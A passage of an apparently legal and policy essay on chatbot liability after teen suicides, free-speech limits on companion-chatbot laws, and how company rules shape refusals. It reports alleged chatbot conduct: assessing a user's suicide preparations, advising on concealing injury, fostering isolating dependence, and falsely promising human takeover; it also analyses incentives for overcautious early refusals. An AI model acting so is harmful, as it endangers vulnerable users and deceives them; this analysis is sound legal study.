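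One way to sort the chatbot allegations is to ask whether the company could fix the fault without changing what any reply says. It could add an age check or a route to a human this way, so complaints that these were missing resemble *Lemmon*. The figure for days without food was part of a reply, so that allegation resembles the mushroom book case. Allegations about a chatbot's affection are harder to place, because its persona is a design choice but users encounter it only through the replies. ChatGPT's alleged assessment of Adam Raine's photograph is closer to the aeronautical chart case, since he was using the system as a tool.

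### Garcia and the rulings since

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway made a similar distinction in the case over Sewell Setzer's death. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as his mother's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Rinkerman quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. This reasoning favors plaintiffs, since almost any harmful sentence depends on some earlier design choice.

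Judge Conway's negligence ruling avoided the distinction between acts and omissions. She held that the defendants owed a duty because releasing the app to the public had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. If the release is the act, a plaintiff does not have to classify each later reply or silence as an act or an omission, or prove a special relationship. Conway also allowed a failure-to-warn claim, based on Megan Garcia's statement that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers.

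A claim of negligence per se, in which breaking a safety statute can establish carelessness, also survived. In *Garcia* the statute was a Florida law on sexual conduct towards minors online. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), four of the eight cases that lawyers described when they asked to join the California suits against OpenAI use the same theory. The theory may become more useful as chatbot statutes take effect, because a family could cite the breach of a required crisis protocol.

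Conway decided only whether Garcia's allegations, if true, would support a claim, and the case settled before anyone could test them. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written after that settlement, found that courts had adopted no general theory of duty or defect for chatbots, and the California cases against OpenAI have not yet produced one. Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Google, seeking to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability.

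Social media litigation is another guide. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that the platforms were not products, but let young users' negligence claims proceed. A California judge who followed her would reject the product claims against OpenAI, and the families would then have to show that the company created the risk or owed a duty to protect. In February 2026 a federal judge in Oakland, who had more than 1,000 similar school cases before her, refused to dismiss a rural Kentucky school district's claims that social media had harmed its students' mental health, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (2026).

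Law360's *How Calif. Ruling Defines Drug Cos.' R&D Responsibilities* explains that in the *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, the California Supreme Court held in 2026 that drugmakers have no duty to bring an allegedly safer alternative to market sooner. Chatbot companies such as OpenAI could argue by analogy that they have no duty to release a safer model sooner. But Adam Raine's parents claim that the model he used was defective, and the patients in *Gilead* made no such claim about the drug they took.

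### Proving that a chatbot caused a suicide

A family that establishes a duty and a breach still has to prove causation. As Ayanian explains, California's test is whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the death, so a chatbot could be a legal cause alongside depression or trouble at home. But judges have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own free act, which breaks the causal link between earlier carelessness and the death. They have made exceptions where the defendant had a duty to prevent suicide, as a psychiatric hospital does, or where the defendant's wrong left the person unable to resist the impulse.

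What a family must prove also depends on which failure they allege. If they allege that a chatbot gave a dangerous answer, jurors would consider whether the user would have found the information elsewhere. The family's case is weaker if the information is common knowledge and stronger if the chatbot assessed the user's own preparations hours before he died. If they allege that the chatbot encouraged him to rely on it, they need evidence that he would otherwise have confided in someone able to help. If they allege that nobody was alerted, they must show that somebody would have received an alert and acted in time.

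Companies will look for other causes in the user's life. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that the two sides in the social media cases argued in September 2026 over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. OpenAI's answer in the Raine case also relies on ChatGPT's refusals. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* quotes the company's claim that ChatGPT repeatedly refused to answer many of Adam's questions about self-harm. Those refusals may help OpenAI show that it was careful about the information ChatGPT gave, but they do not address the allegation that ChatGPT drew Adam away from his family.

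### The privacy cost of a duty to warn

OpenAI suspended a Canadian teenager's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and considered telling the police. Lior reports that the company decided not to because the chats did not meet its threshold, which required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. The teenager opened a second account. In February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

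The victims' families could argue that OpenAI undertook to deal with the danger when it investigated and banned the shooter. This argument is weak on its own, because nobody in Tumbler Ridge relied on OpenAI or was in more danger than if it had never investigated. A claim modelled on *Tarasoff* fits the facts better, although OpenAI may not have known whom she would attack. OpenAI argues that the suits belong in British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). If the judge agrees, a Canadian court will decide whether OpenAI had a duty to report her.

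Lior supports a narrow duty to protect or warn, limited to conversations that automated systems flag as dangerous. She argues that this duty may be easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists, because the law gives less protection to what users tell a chatbot. But weak protection is a poor reason to weaken it further, since people tell chatbots things they would tell a therapist. Lior acknowledges that a broad duty could lead an AI company to monitor the private conversations of millions of people, far more than the number of patients a therapist sees.

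False alarms would be common even with an accurate monitor. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 1,000 of them are about to attack someone. A monitor that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users would flag 900 attackers and about 100,000 harmless people. Without further checks, the police would receive about 110 mistaken reports for every correct one. Human reviewers could remove many of the mistakes, but only by reading the private conversations of about 100,000 harmless people.

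A duty based on what a company knows could also encourage it to stop monitoring users. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance because so much evidence of harm already exists. In another case she discusses, a father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son Jonathan Gavalas's account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. Those flags are his best evidence that Google knew of the danger, and he would not have them if Google had never monitored the account.

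Notifying a third party intrudes less on a user's privacy if the user has agreed to it. Lior suggests that even adults might name an emergency contact before using a chatbot. In May 2026 OpenAI began offering adults a similar optional feature, with trained reviewers checking each automated warning before the company notifies anyone. But the feature doesn't help adults who have nobody to name, and they may be the most dependent on the chatbot.

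A court can also make private chats public after a death. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered OpenAI to unseal the shooter's chats with narrow redactions, rejecting an argument based on a federal privacy statute. Her order concerned court records, so it does not oblige a company to report a living user.

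### What liability rewards

Tort law currently gives companies a more reliable incentive to make chatbots refuse early and be less intimate than to make them escalate. An early refusal removes the reply that a plaintiff can most easily call an act, and it carries little risk because the user has not yet come to rely on the chatbot. Refusing after the user has confided in the chatbot every night for three months is riskier for both the user and the company. Less intimacy removes an alleged design defect and much of the evidence for a special relationship or an undertaking.

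Tort law gives companies mixed incentives to escalate. A company that has promised human help, or whose staff have read a child's plans, has good reason to act on what it knows. If nobody has reviewed an adult's messages, the company can still argue that it had no duty, and building a monitor would create evidence against it. Design-defect claims give it a reason to escalate, because a plaintiff can argue that the lack of a crisis route is a flaw in the product.

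The product with the least legal risk may therefore be a formal chatbot that ends the conversation at the first mention of suicide and keeps few records. It would not describe suicide methods or encourage attachment, but it could leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to. Tort law can discourage that design only if judges accept that abandoning a user may breach an undertaking, or that a chatbot without a route to help is defective. Until they do, the pressure to provide that help must come mainly from statutes that require a crisis protocol.

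## Content and conduct in free speech law

A US statute that requires a crisis protocol, or bars a chatbot from flattering a child, must satisfy the First Amendment, which forbids Congress and the states from abridging the freedom of speech. The amendment binds only governments, so it applies if New York orders OpenAI to train ChatGPT never to flatter a teenager, but not if OpenAI chooses to do so itself.

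Judges in some other legal systems weigh a rule's benefits against how much it restricts speech, whereas American judges first classify the rule, and the classification often decides the case. The European Convention on Human Rights lets a state restrict expression when necessary in a democratic society to protect, among other things, health or the rights of others. Canadian courts ask whether a limit is reasonable and justified.

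### The steps in an American case

The court first asks whether the rule restricts speech at all. A fire code for data centres doesn't, even though chatbots run in them.

If the rule does restrict speech, the court asks whether it is content-based, meaning that it applies because of what somebody says. A ban on loudspeakers after midnight is content-neutral because a police officer can enforce it without knowing what is being said, while a ban on loudspeaker messages about the mayor is content-based. A ban that covers only criticism of the mayor also discriminates by viewpoint, and judges regard that as the worst kind of content-based rule.

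The answer determines the level of scrutiny, or how much the state must prove to keep its rule.

| Kind of rule | Scrutiny | What the state must usually show |
|---|---|---|
| Content-based | Strict | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |
| Content-neutral, but restricts speech | Intermediate | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and a burden not substantially greater than necessary |
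| Does not restrict speech | Rational basis | A rational link to a legitimate interest |

States rarely win under strict scrutiny and rarely lose under rational basis review, so lawyers fight hardest over the classification.

A few content-based rules, such as those against fraud, defamation and obscenity, escape strict scrutiny because they have a long history. Courts are also more lenient when a law makes a business disclose plain facts about what it sells. A requirement that a chatbot identify itself as software fits that exception fairly well, but a reminder to take a break fits less well because it is advice. Corbin Barthold (2026) of the think tank TechFreedom argues in *AI + 1A* that such a reminder makes the company voice the government's opinion. He would apply strict scrutiny to both requirements, because he thinks the exception covers only commercial transactions and the prevention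 of deception.

Children have free speech rights too. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. A state may keep sexual material from children if it is obscene for their age, even when adults may buy it. But the Court held that a state has no general power to shield children from ideas it considers unsuitable. The Court also rejected the argument that games deserve less protection because players take part in the violence, which weakens the similar argument that chatbots deserve less protection because they interact with the user.

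A state therefore can't defend a chatbot rule just by pointing out that the rule applies only to minors. The state does have a compelling interest in minors' physical and psychological welfare, so the dispute is usually about whether it has enough evidence of harm and whether a narrower rule would work.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Judge Anne Conway addressed the first of these questions in May 2025, in the case over Sewell Setzer's death. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". She thought the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech.

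In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute traces the judge's reasoning in the Character.AI lawsuit to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media. If a platform writes an algorithm to remove posts that support some position, the algorithm carries out a choice that people made. Barrett doubted that the same is true when a company leaves the choice to an AI. On that view, nobody at Character.AI decided that the Daenerys character should urge a boy to come home, so the lawsuit did not threaten any speaker's freedom.

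Conway did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected, and she accepted that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive speech. The case settled before she decided whether the output is protected, and her order doesn't bind other judges.

Barthold bases his reply to Conway on that right to receive. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required a man to return a postcard before the post office would deliver a Chinese communist magazine to him. The Court relied on the reader's rights, not those of the publisher in Peking. If a reader's right is enough, it shouldn't matter whether a human meant any particular sentence of a chatbot's reply.

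Barthold also argues that companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data, set a model's objectives and design its guardrails. But a company that claims its chatbot's replies as its own expression will find it harder to convince a jury in a tort case that it isn't responsible for them.

Thayer thinks chatbots deserve much weaker protection than bookstores or social media. He argues that a chatbot, unlike a librarian, may encourage a child to fall in love with it and keep this secret from his parents. He adds that a chatbot is no more a public square than a child's diary is. The diary is a poor example for his argument, since few people would want the state to regulate what a child writes in one.

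Lawyers for the families take a similar view. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Matthew Bergman, founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, argues that chatbot output isn't meant to communicate a person's thoughts. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology replies that leaving output unprotected would let governments restrict viewpoints in anything built on a language model. For example, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor. Judges have a strong reason to avoid that result, so a rule that output is never protected seems unlikely to last, whether or not courts accept the companies' claim to be speakers.

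### The claim that companion features are design

Supporters of companion laws have a second argument, which applies even if chatbot output is speech. They say the laws regulate a product's design, not the content of its output. *Model Legislation* (2025), from the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a conservative think tank, includes a draft bill that would bar minors from companion chatbots. It advises states to make clear that the ban is "not a content-based restriction but a regulation based on the features". It defines a companion by its human-like features, features that promote engagement, and unprompted contact with users.

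The argument is sound for some features. A notification from an AI companion at two in the morning wakes a girl whether it expresses love or offers help with algebra, so a state could ban overnight notifications regardless of their content. It could cap session length on the same basis.

The argument that a rule regulates conduct rather than content is much weaker when the rule restricts human-like features. A text chatbot seems human mainly because of what it writes, so a regulator can't identify these features without looking at the words.

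The Supreme Court dealt with a similar relabelling in *Chiles v. Salazar*, which it decided by eight votes to one on 31 March 2026. Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, challenged the law as it applied to her. Colorado replied that it was regulating a treatment, which is conduct, and that any effect on speech was incidental. Two lower courts agreed and applied rational basis review.

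Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, held that the lower courts should have applied a much stricter test. Speech doesn't become conduct because a state calls it a treatment, he wrote, and the First Amendment is "no word game". The ruling doesn't affect Colorado's ban on physical treatments. The justices sent the case back without striking down the whole law.

Gorsuch described two situations in which a law restricts speech only incidentally. In the first, the speech, such as an offer to sell contraband, is bound up with separate unlawful conduct. In the second, the law forbids an act for reasons unrelated to any message. For example, a ban on outdoor fires also applies to a protester who burns a flag.

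A chatbot's "I missed you" fits neither situation. It is not part of a crime, and a state that bans it does so because of what a child will understand it to mean. Calling the sentence a companion feature is much like calling Chiles's counselling a therapeutic modality. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, draws this conclusion about AI laws in general. In *SCOTUS to Colorado*, it argues that the decision "foreclosed" the strategy of presenting limits on speech as rules about business conduct.

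That reading goes too far in two respects. Nobody doubted that Chiles, a human, was speaking, so the decision can't settle the question Conway left open. Colorado's law also discriminated by viewpoint, because it let a counsellor help a gay teenager accept his orientation but not help him try to change it.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately about that second point. Kagan agreed with the result but thought a content-based, viewpoint-neutral law would raise "a different and more difficult question". She noted that the Supreme Court has often relaxed its scrutiny of laws that raised no real concern that the government was suppressing ideas. She suggested that neutral rules about what doctors and counsellors say to patients might qualify. A state could argue that banning chatbots from calling themselves a child's friend doesn't suppress any idea that people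 want to debate. But it would have to persuade a court to extend her reasoning from health care to consumer software, and only two justices signed her opinion.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented and would have asked what the state was trying to do. If it was regulating medical care that happened to consist of words, she thought the effect on speech was incidental and needed no heightened scrutiny. New York could similarly argue that it wants to prevent dependence and self-harm, not silence an opinion. But Jackson limited her argument to health professionals treating patients, who owe those patients duties that the law has long enforced. A companion chatbot has no licence, and its maker usually denies that it provides care, so even the dissent gives states only modest help.

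Gorsuch's comments on malpractice may matter as much for chatbots as the main holding. Colorado compared its law to malpractice suits, which can also punish a professional for bad advice. Gorsuch answered that a malpractice plaintiff must prove that a breach of duty injured her, which leaves some breathing room for speech. Colorado, by contrast, threatened counsellors with fines and the loss of their licences merely for expressing a view. Adam Raine's parents have to prove an injury and its cause, while New York's attorney general can apparently seek a penalty for a prohibited output without showing that it hurt anyone. Free speech law may therefore allow a lawsuit over a death more readily than a fine for the same output.

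### Age checks

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography websites check their users' ages. Minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them, but adults have a right to see much of it. The Court treated the burden on adults as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny. EPPC tells states to rely on the decision when they defend age checks for AI companions.

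Thayer reads it even more broadly. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a power to regulate something includes the ordinary means of doing so, and Thayer infers that a state may impose any check online that it could impose on a shop. He compares a chatbot to a swimming pool, which the owner has to fence because it attracts children. He wants states to require an account and an age check for every chatbot, and he argues that a rule covering all chatbots is content-neutral.

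Barthold replies that *Paxton* concerned only material obscene for minors, which doesn't include friendly conversation. He has the better argument about companion chatbots. Texas could already forbid anyone to supply pornography to children, and the age check enforced that rule. A state that wants to keep affectionate conversation from children must first show that the law allows this, and *Paxton* doesn't support that claim. It does support an age check for sexual role play, and Barthold accepts that a state may keep chatbots from having sexually explicit exchanges with minors.

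His proposal follows from that distinction. The chatbot would ask for proof of age only when a user requests something that minors have no right to see. This works for information restrictions because they apply to particular requests. An interaction restriction affects how the chatbot writes every reply, so a company that wants to relax it for adults has to know the user's age from the start.

### Feeds and parental consent

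Lower courts have been distinguishing design from content in disputes over social media. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled on NetChoice's challenge to a California law that limits personalised feeds for minors. The law's supporters call these feeds addictive, and at the hearing Judge Ryan Nelson compared addictive algorithms to tobacco and said they might be worse than a carcinogen. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*, the court found that one provision, which requires platforms to hide like counts from minors, is likely unconstitutional. It left open whether the limits on feeds are valid as applied to particular platforms, and TikTok has since sued over those limits.

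Hiding like counts removes information a teenager would otherwise read, while limiting personalisation changes how the software chooses posts without changing the posts themselves. The Ninth Circuit treated the two differently, which suggests that how a platform works is easier to regulate than what it displays. The court did not hold that feeds are unprotected.

States had a clearer win in the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026). Ohio requires social media companies to get a parent's consent before a child under 16 opens an account. A district judge had blocked the law, but a divided panel reversed that decision on 18 June, though its three judges disagreed on nearly every other issue.

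Judge Eric Clay found the law content-based. Ohio considers such things as a site's subject matter and the celebrities on it when deciding whether the site is likely to attract children, and the law exempts comment sections on established news sites. Clay applied strict scrutiny, the strictest test, and held that the law survived. Judge Alice Batchelder doubted that strict scrutiny was appropriate but didn't decide the question, because she thought NetChoice had not shown enough to attack the law as a whole. Judge Ritz would have struck the law down.

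Clay's reasons would still be useful to a state defending a companion law. He distinguished *Brown* on the ground that Ohio's law restricts no subject and only involves parents in a child's decision to join. He also thought Ohio's evidence was better than California's. It included a US Surgeon General's advisory, and Batchelder cited a study in which researchers associated Facebook's gradual arrival at American colleges with a 9% rise in depression and a 12% rise in anxiety. Clay accepted that most of the other evidence showed only correlation. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court had faulted California for offering no direct causal proof.

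A state defending a companion law might have less evidence to offer, since the chatbots are newer and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* called the evidence on their psychological effects mixed. Part of Clay's reasoning also would not apply to an outright ban on a feature, because he relied on parents being able to consent. New York's law has no provision for parental consent to the twelve features.

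The ruling has drawn much criticism. Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, calls it an unusual setback for NetChoice. In *Netchoice stories*, a Techdirt collection by Masnick and Gellis, Mike Masnick accuses the court of falling for a moral panic and warns that age checks are spreading beyond pornography. The free speech group FIRE, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*, objects that Ohio burdens communication without showing a compelling need. It also argues that the law forces adults to verify their ages, though Ohio's lawyer told the district court that companies could rely on the age a user gives.

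Clay and Batchelder both held that NetChoice could not assert the rights of the children who use its members' sites. Clay reasoned that companies profit from holding children's attention, so their interests conflict with the children's. Conway, however, had let Character.AI assert its users' rights. If other courts follow the Sixth Circuit, a chatbot company might have to rely on its own speech rights, where Barrett's doubt applies, and teenagers might have to sue to assert their own right to receive a chatbot's replies.

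### Three New York clauses

New York's S 9051-B contains different kinds of rules, and three of its clauses show how the doctrine might divide them. A useful test is whether the attorney general would have to read the chatbot's message to find a violation.

**The twelve-hour limit on personal information** comes closest to a design rule. Suppose the chatbot asks the 15-year-old, "How is your knee?" The question is lawful if she mentioned her knee ten minutes ago in the same session, but not if she mentioned it yesterday. The words are the same in both cases, so an investigator would have to check when the system passed the information to the model. A company could comply by switching off memory between sessions for minors, without reviewing any replies.

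The clause isn't perfectly neutral, because it covers health information and personal matters but not, say, which chapter of a textbook a pupil has reached. Somebody has to read the stored material to know whether the clause applies. Calling a rule a privacy measure doesn't guarantee lenient review either. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records for marketing. But Vermont had singled out marketers and their message, while New York's clause applies regardless of what the chatbot uses the information to say, so intermediate scrutiny seems likelier. Even under that standard, the state would have to answer the objection about the peanut allergy.

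The state can't enforce the ban on implying a relationship without reading what the chatbot says, because only the meaning of the words separates "I'm your friend," which breaks the ban, from "I'm a program," which doesn't. Under *Chiles*, the state would struggle to argue that the ban regulates conduct rather than speech.

New York's best defence is that many such statements deceive children. This defence is strongest for professional relationships, because a character that claims to be a licensed psychotherapist is making a false statement of fact that a child may act on. Even Barthold would let a state prohibit false claims of licensure. The defence is weaker for friendship, because people disagree about whether a chatbot can be a friend, and a teenager may call one a friend while knowing it is software. Falsehood alone is also not enough to justify a restriction. The Supreme Court held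 in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that the First Amendment protected a man who lied about winning a military medal.

If a court applied strict scrutiny, it would ask whether a less restrictive rule would protect children. For example, the state could require the chatbot to answer truthfully when a child asks what it is, or ban only claims to be human or professionally qualified. Kagan's approach gives New York its best chance of avoiding that question, because the clause favours no side in a public debate.

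**The ban on flattery** is the most open of the three to a free speech challenge, because a regulator has to read the message and judge whether the praise was deserved. Suppose a 16-year-old asks a chatbot about her essay in favour of lowering the voting age, and it replies that the argument is brilliant. To decide whether that is flattery, the attorney general would have to judge the merits of a political argument, which is what the rule against content discrimination exists to prevent.

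The clause also restricts praise but not criticism. A chatbot may call the essay weak but risks a penalty for calling it brilliant, which a company's lawyer would describe as viewpoint discrimination. New York could answer that the clause applies to insincere praise on every subject, regardless of the essay's position on the voting age. Barthold raises much the same objection to a Michigan bill against chatbots that prioritize validating a user's beliefs. He is open to the idea that a state may stop a chatbot from persuading a minor to commit suicide, but doubts that it may stop one from agreeing too much with a minor's opinions.

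The law's history makes the flattery clause harder to defend. The legislators' own January bill covered flattery only when a chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety, and a challenger could cite that bill as a less restrictive alternative. It would still have covered a chatbot that praised a girl's plan to keep fasting.

S 9051-B also raises a vagueness problem because it doesn't define flattery. A law must give people fair notice of what it forbids and must not leave enforcement to an official's taste. In the Ohio case, the Sixth Circuit cited a ban on advertisements that were "controversial" or not "aesthetically pleasing" as an example of a rule that is too vague. But courts demand less precision when a law carries only civil penalties, and some flattery is obvious to anyone.

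New York's exemptions depend on what a chatbot can discuss, which weakens all three clauses regardless of their wording. Clay treated Ohio's exemption for news sites as a reason to call that state's whole law content-based. A judge who followed his reasoning could apply strict scrutiny even to the limit on memory.

### Rules against promoting self-harm

Some restrictions on information may hold up better in court than the rules on tone, even though they are content-based by definition, which counts against them. Preventing a child's suicide is as compelling an interest as a state can have, and a rule against assisting one can be narrow.

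The Minnesota Supreme Court drew that line in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), a case about a man who posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged strangers to kill themselves. The court held that the state could punish assisting a suicide, even when the assistance consists of words, but it struck down the bans on advising and encouraging suicide because they covered too much protected speech. In New York's clause on self-harm, "facilitate" resembles assisting, while "endorse" and "promote" are closer to encouraging. The New York law protects only minors, which should make all three words easier for the state to defend.

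A narrow rule of this kind would cover ChatGPT's alleged assessment of Adam Raine's preparations, but it would not justify barring chatbots from all discussion of suicide. Barthold makes this objection to the crisis protocol in California's SB 243. He thinks the duty to refer a user to a crisis line might survive strict scrutiny, because the referral reaches a person in danger when she needs it. He considers a duty to end the conversation unconstitutional and possibly dangerous, since a chatbot could follow the narrower course of giving the referral and continuing to talk. He concedes that the statute can be read to allow this, but expects cautious companies to have their chatbots stop talking.

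Free speech doctrine therefore doesn't favour interaction restrictions as a class, even though describing them as rules about design or conduct suggests that it should. Rules about mechanisms such as memory, notifications and session length are the most likely to be upheld. Narrow bans on helping a child to harm herself could also be upheld. Rules about warmth, praise and friendship, which most closely address the harm alleged in Sewell Setzer's case, are the least likely to be.

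### Lawsuits so far

No challenge to a companion chatbot law was publicly known in early December 2026, though a recent or little-noticed suit could exist. Challenges to related laws meant to protect minors online are common. Batchelder's opinion in the Ohio case cites litigation over such laws in a dozen other states.

Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, reports that NetChoice sued the state on 13 November over a law that makes websites display warnings written by the state. Dickerson (2026), in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*, reports another suit over the SAFE for Kids Act, New York's law on social media feeds. In a complaint against a similar warning law in Minnesota, NetChoice (2026) quotes *Chiles* and notes that a judge has already blocked Colorado's version. Those cases will test how far states can go in making companies deliver health messages, which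 bears on the break reminders in chatbot laws.

Companies may hesitate to argue in court that they have a right to flatter children. Masnick recalls that most of the internet industry stayed out of *Paxton* because it didn't want to be seen defending pornography, and he thinks that decision is now hurting the industry. A trade association can spare its members some of the embarrassment by suing in its own name.

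A company or association could sue over S 9051-B before the law takes effect, without waiting for a penalty. Chiles sued before Colorado had disciplined her, and the Supreme Court accepted that she faced a credible threat of enforcement. Under *Moody*, a challenger who wants a court to strike down a whole law must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the valid ones. New York's clause on sexually explicit material is probably valid in most cases, so a challenger would do better to attack the clauses one at a time, beginning with the obvious choice, the clause on flattery.

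## What each design asks a model to refuse

OpenAI can forbid ChatGPT from calling itself a teenager's friend without defending the rule in court, and chatbot companies have written many rules of this kind. A legislature can ban "flattery" without specifying an alternative, but the people who train a model have to decide what it will write instead.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The Spec sets out rules and gives sample requests, with possible replies marked as compliant or as violations. Each rule has a rank. Nobody can override a root rule, but users can change some lower-ranking rules. One of these is the rule against gratuitous abuse, so ChatGPT may mock a balding professor's hairline if he asks it to.

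### What ChatGPT must withhold

OpenAI's (2025) root rule on self-harm restricts information and also prescribes how the model should treat the person. The October 2025 version bars the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. It also requires the model to convey that the user is not alone and to advise anyone in imminent danger to get help immediately. The same approach applies when the context strongly suggests a danger to life, even if the user never mentions suicide.

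The list of forbidden subjects is longer for teenagers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise principles from December 2025 under which ChatGPT refuses to take part in self-harm, sexualised or violent role play, dangerous activities, substance misuse, or any effort to conceal harm. The ban on concealment would cover ChatGPT's alleged advice to Adam Raine on hiding an injury.

Under OpenAI's rule on illicit behaviour, whether a model may supply a fact can depend on what the user says he intends to do with it. The model may work out the volume of a spherical bomb for a user who hasn't said he means to build one, but it must refuse a user who says he is building one. It must refuse even though the formula is in geometry textbooks, because OpenAI reasons that helping someone who has declared a harmful aim would implicitly endorse that aim. On this reasoning, a chatbot may have to withhold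 information that is freely available elsewhere.

The same rule forbids the model from asking users what they intend when deciding whether to refuse. This spares ordinary users from being questioned, but it would be a poor rule for self-harm, where clinicians are taught to ask directly about suicidal thoughts.

Availability justifies one exception. The model may translate, summarise or reformat some sensitive text that a user supplies, because the user already has the text and other tools could do the same job. It must not add new details or fix errors in dangerous instructions, and rules such as the one on self-harm still apply.

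### How chatbots may relate to users

In October 2025 OpenAI added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties" to the Model Spec. OpenAI says the section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even when a user sees the assistant as a companion. It covers adults, whom the strictest American statutes leave out.

The teen rules of August 2026 are more specific. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* quotes Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, saying the model "shouldn't call itself a friend". Teenagers also get more frequent break reminders, with a note that nobody has to answer ChatGPT straight away. In *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026), Allison Mishkin, the company's head of child development, says her team listed the cues that might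 lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model.

In October 2025 OpenAI published a sample reply to a user who says he prefers talking to AI over real people. ChatGPT tells him that it is really glad he enjoys their conversations, that it is there to supplement what people give him, that he can come back at any time, and that he deserves connection with others too. It then asks what makes talking to it easier. OpenAI wrote the reply for users in general, but ten months later its teen rules would have ruled out the opening, because being glad is a feeling. New York's clause on human emotions would probably rule it out too.

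OpenAI mostly lets families decide whether ChatGPT uses memory with teenagers. It says parents who link their account to a teenager's can turn memory off, whereas New York will limit its use for every minor. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, eligible American teenagers can also connect their medical records to ChatGPT. From January, New York's memory clause may prevent ChatGPT from using those records the next day, depending on whether a connected record counts as information acquired from the user.

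Other companies draw the lines elsewhere:

- **Anthropic** keeps minors out. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 allows Claude to give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other support. Common Sense Media's *Claude* advises teenagers not to use Claude for mental health or emotional support at all.
- **Character.AI** has relied on filters. A clause in its guidelines, which ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Community Guidelines* reproduces, describes a separate model for under-18s with more conservative classifiers and a narrower choice of characters. The clause concerns sensitive and suggestive content, and a character could comply with it while telling a child that they were soulmates. The company has since ended open-ended chat for minors.
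- **Google** tells its Gemini app not to give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, which is an information restriction.
- **Meta** announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters, and The Next Web reports that in July it said it would alert parents to conversations about self-harm with its AI.

### Seven kinds of reply

A *full refusal* declines the whole request. It is easy to train and test, but OpenAI often treats it as second best. If a user writes that he wants to shoot someone, the Model Spec prefers a reply that acknowledges he may be angry or overwhelmed and suggests talking to someone he trusts. It rates a bare "I can't help with that" as having minor issues and advice on getting a gun as a violation.

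A *partial answer* gives the safe part of what the user wanted. Someone who asks for a pamphlet to recruit young people to ISIS gets an explanation of how such pamphlets work and how to recognise when somebody is being radicalised. Writing the pamphlet is a violation even if a disclaimer comes first. OpenAI made partial answers the Model Spec's general style in September 2025, when it replaced its older guidance on refusals with safe completions.

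A *supportive answer without the dangerous detail* prioritizes the person's wellbeing over the request. The 15-year-old who asks how long she can fast would get no figure, but she would read that people recover from eating problems and that she should tell an adult today. The reply would not suggest that she broke a rule by asking.

With a *changed tone*, the model gives the same facts more gently or more formally. A company can also switch to a different model. In autumn 2025, OpenAI was routing the sensitive parts of conversations to models that handled distress better, and ChatGPT said which model was active only if the user asked.

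A *referral* directs the user to a helpline, a professional or someone they know. The model can write it into the reply, or separate software can display it. Anthropic uses separate software to display its helpline banner, so a false alarm doesn't change Claude's answer.

*Human escalation* brings in another person. A chatbot usually can't do this alone, and the Model Spec labels it overstepping for a model to claim that it is contacting the police about a stranger outside the user's home. The compliant reply tells the user to call the police. Zane Shamblin's parents allege that a chatbot made him a similar false promise, that a human would take over.

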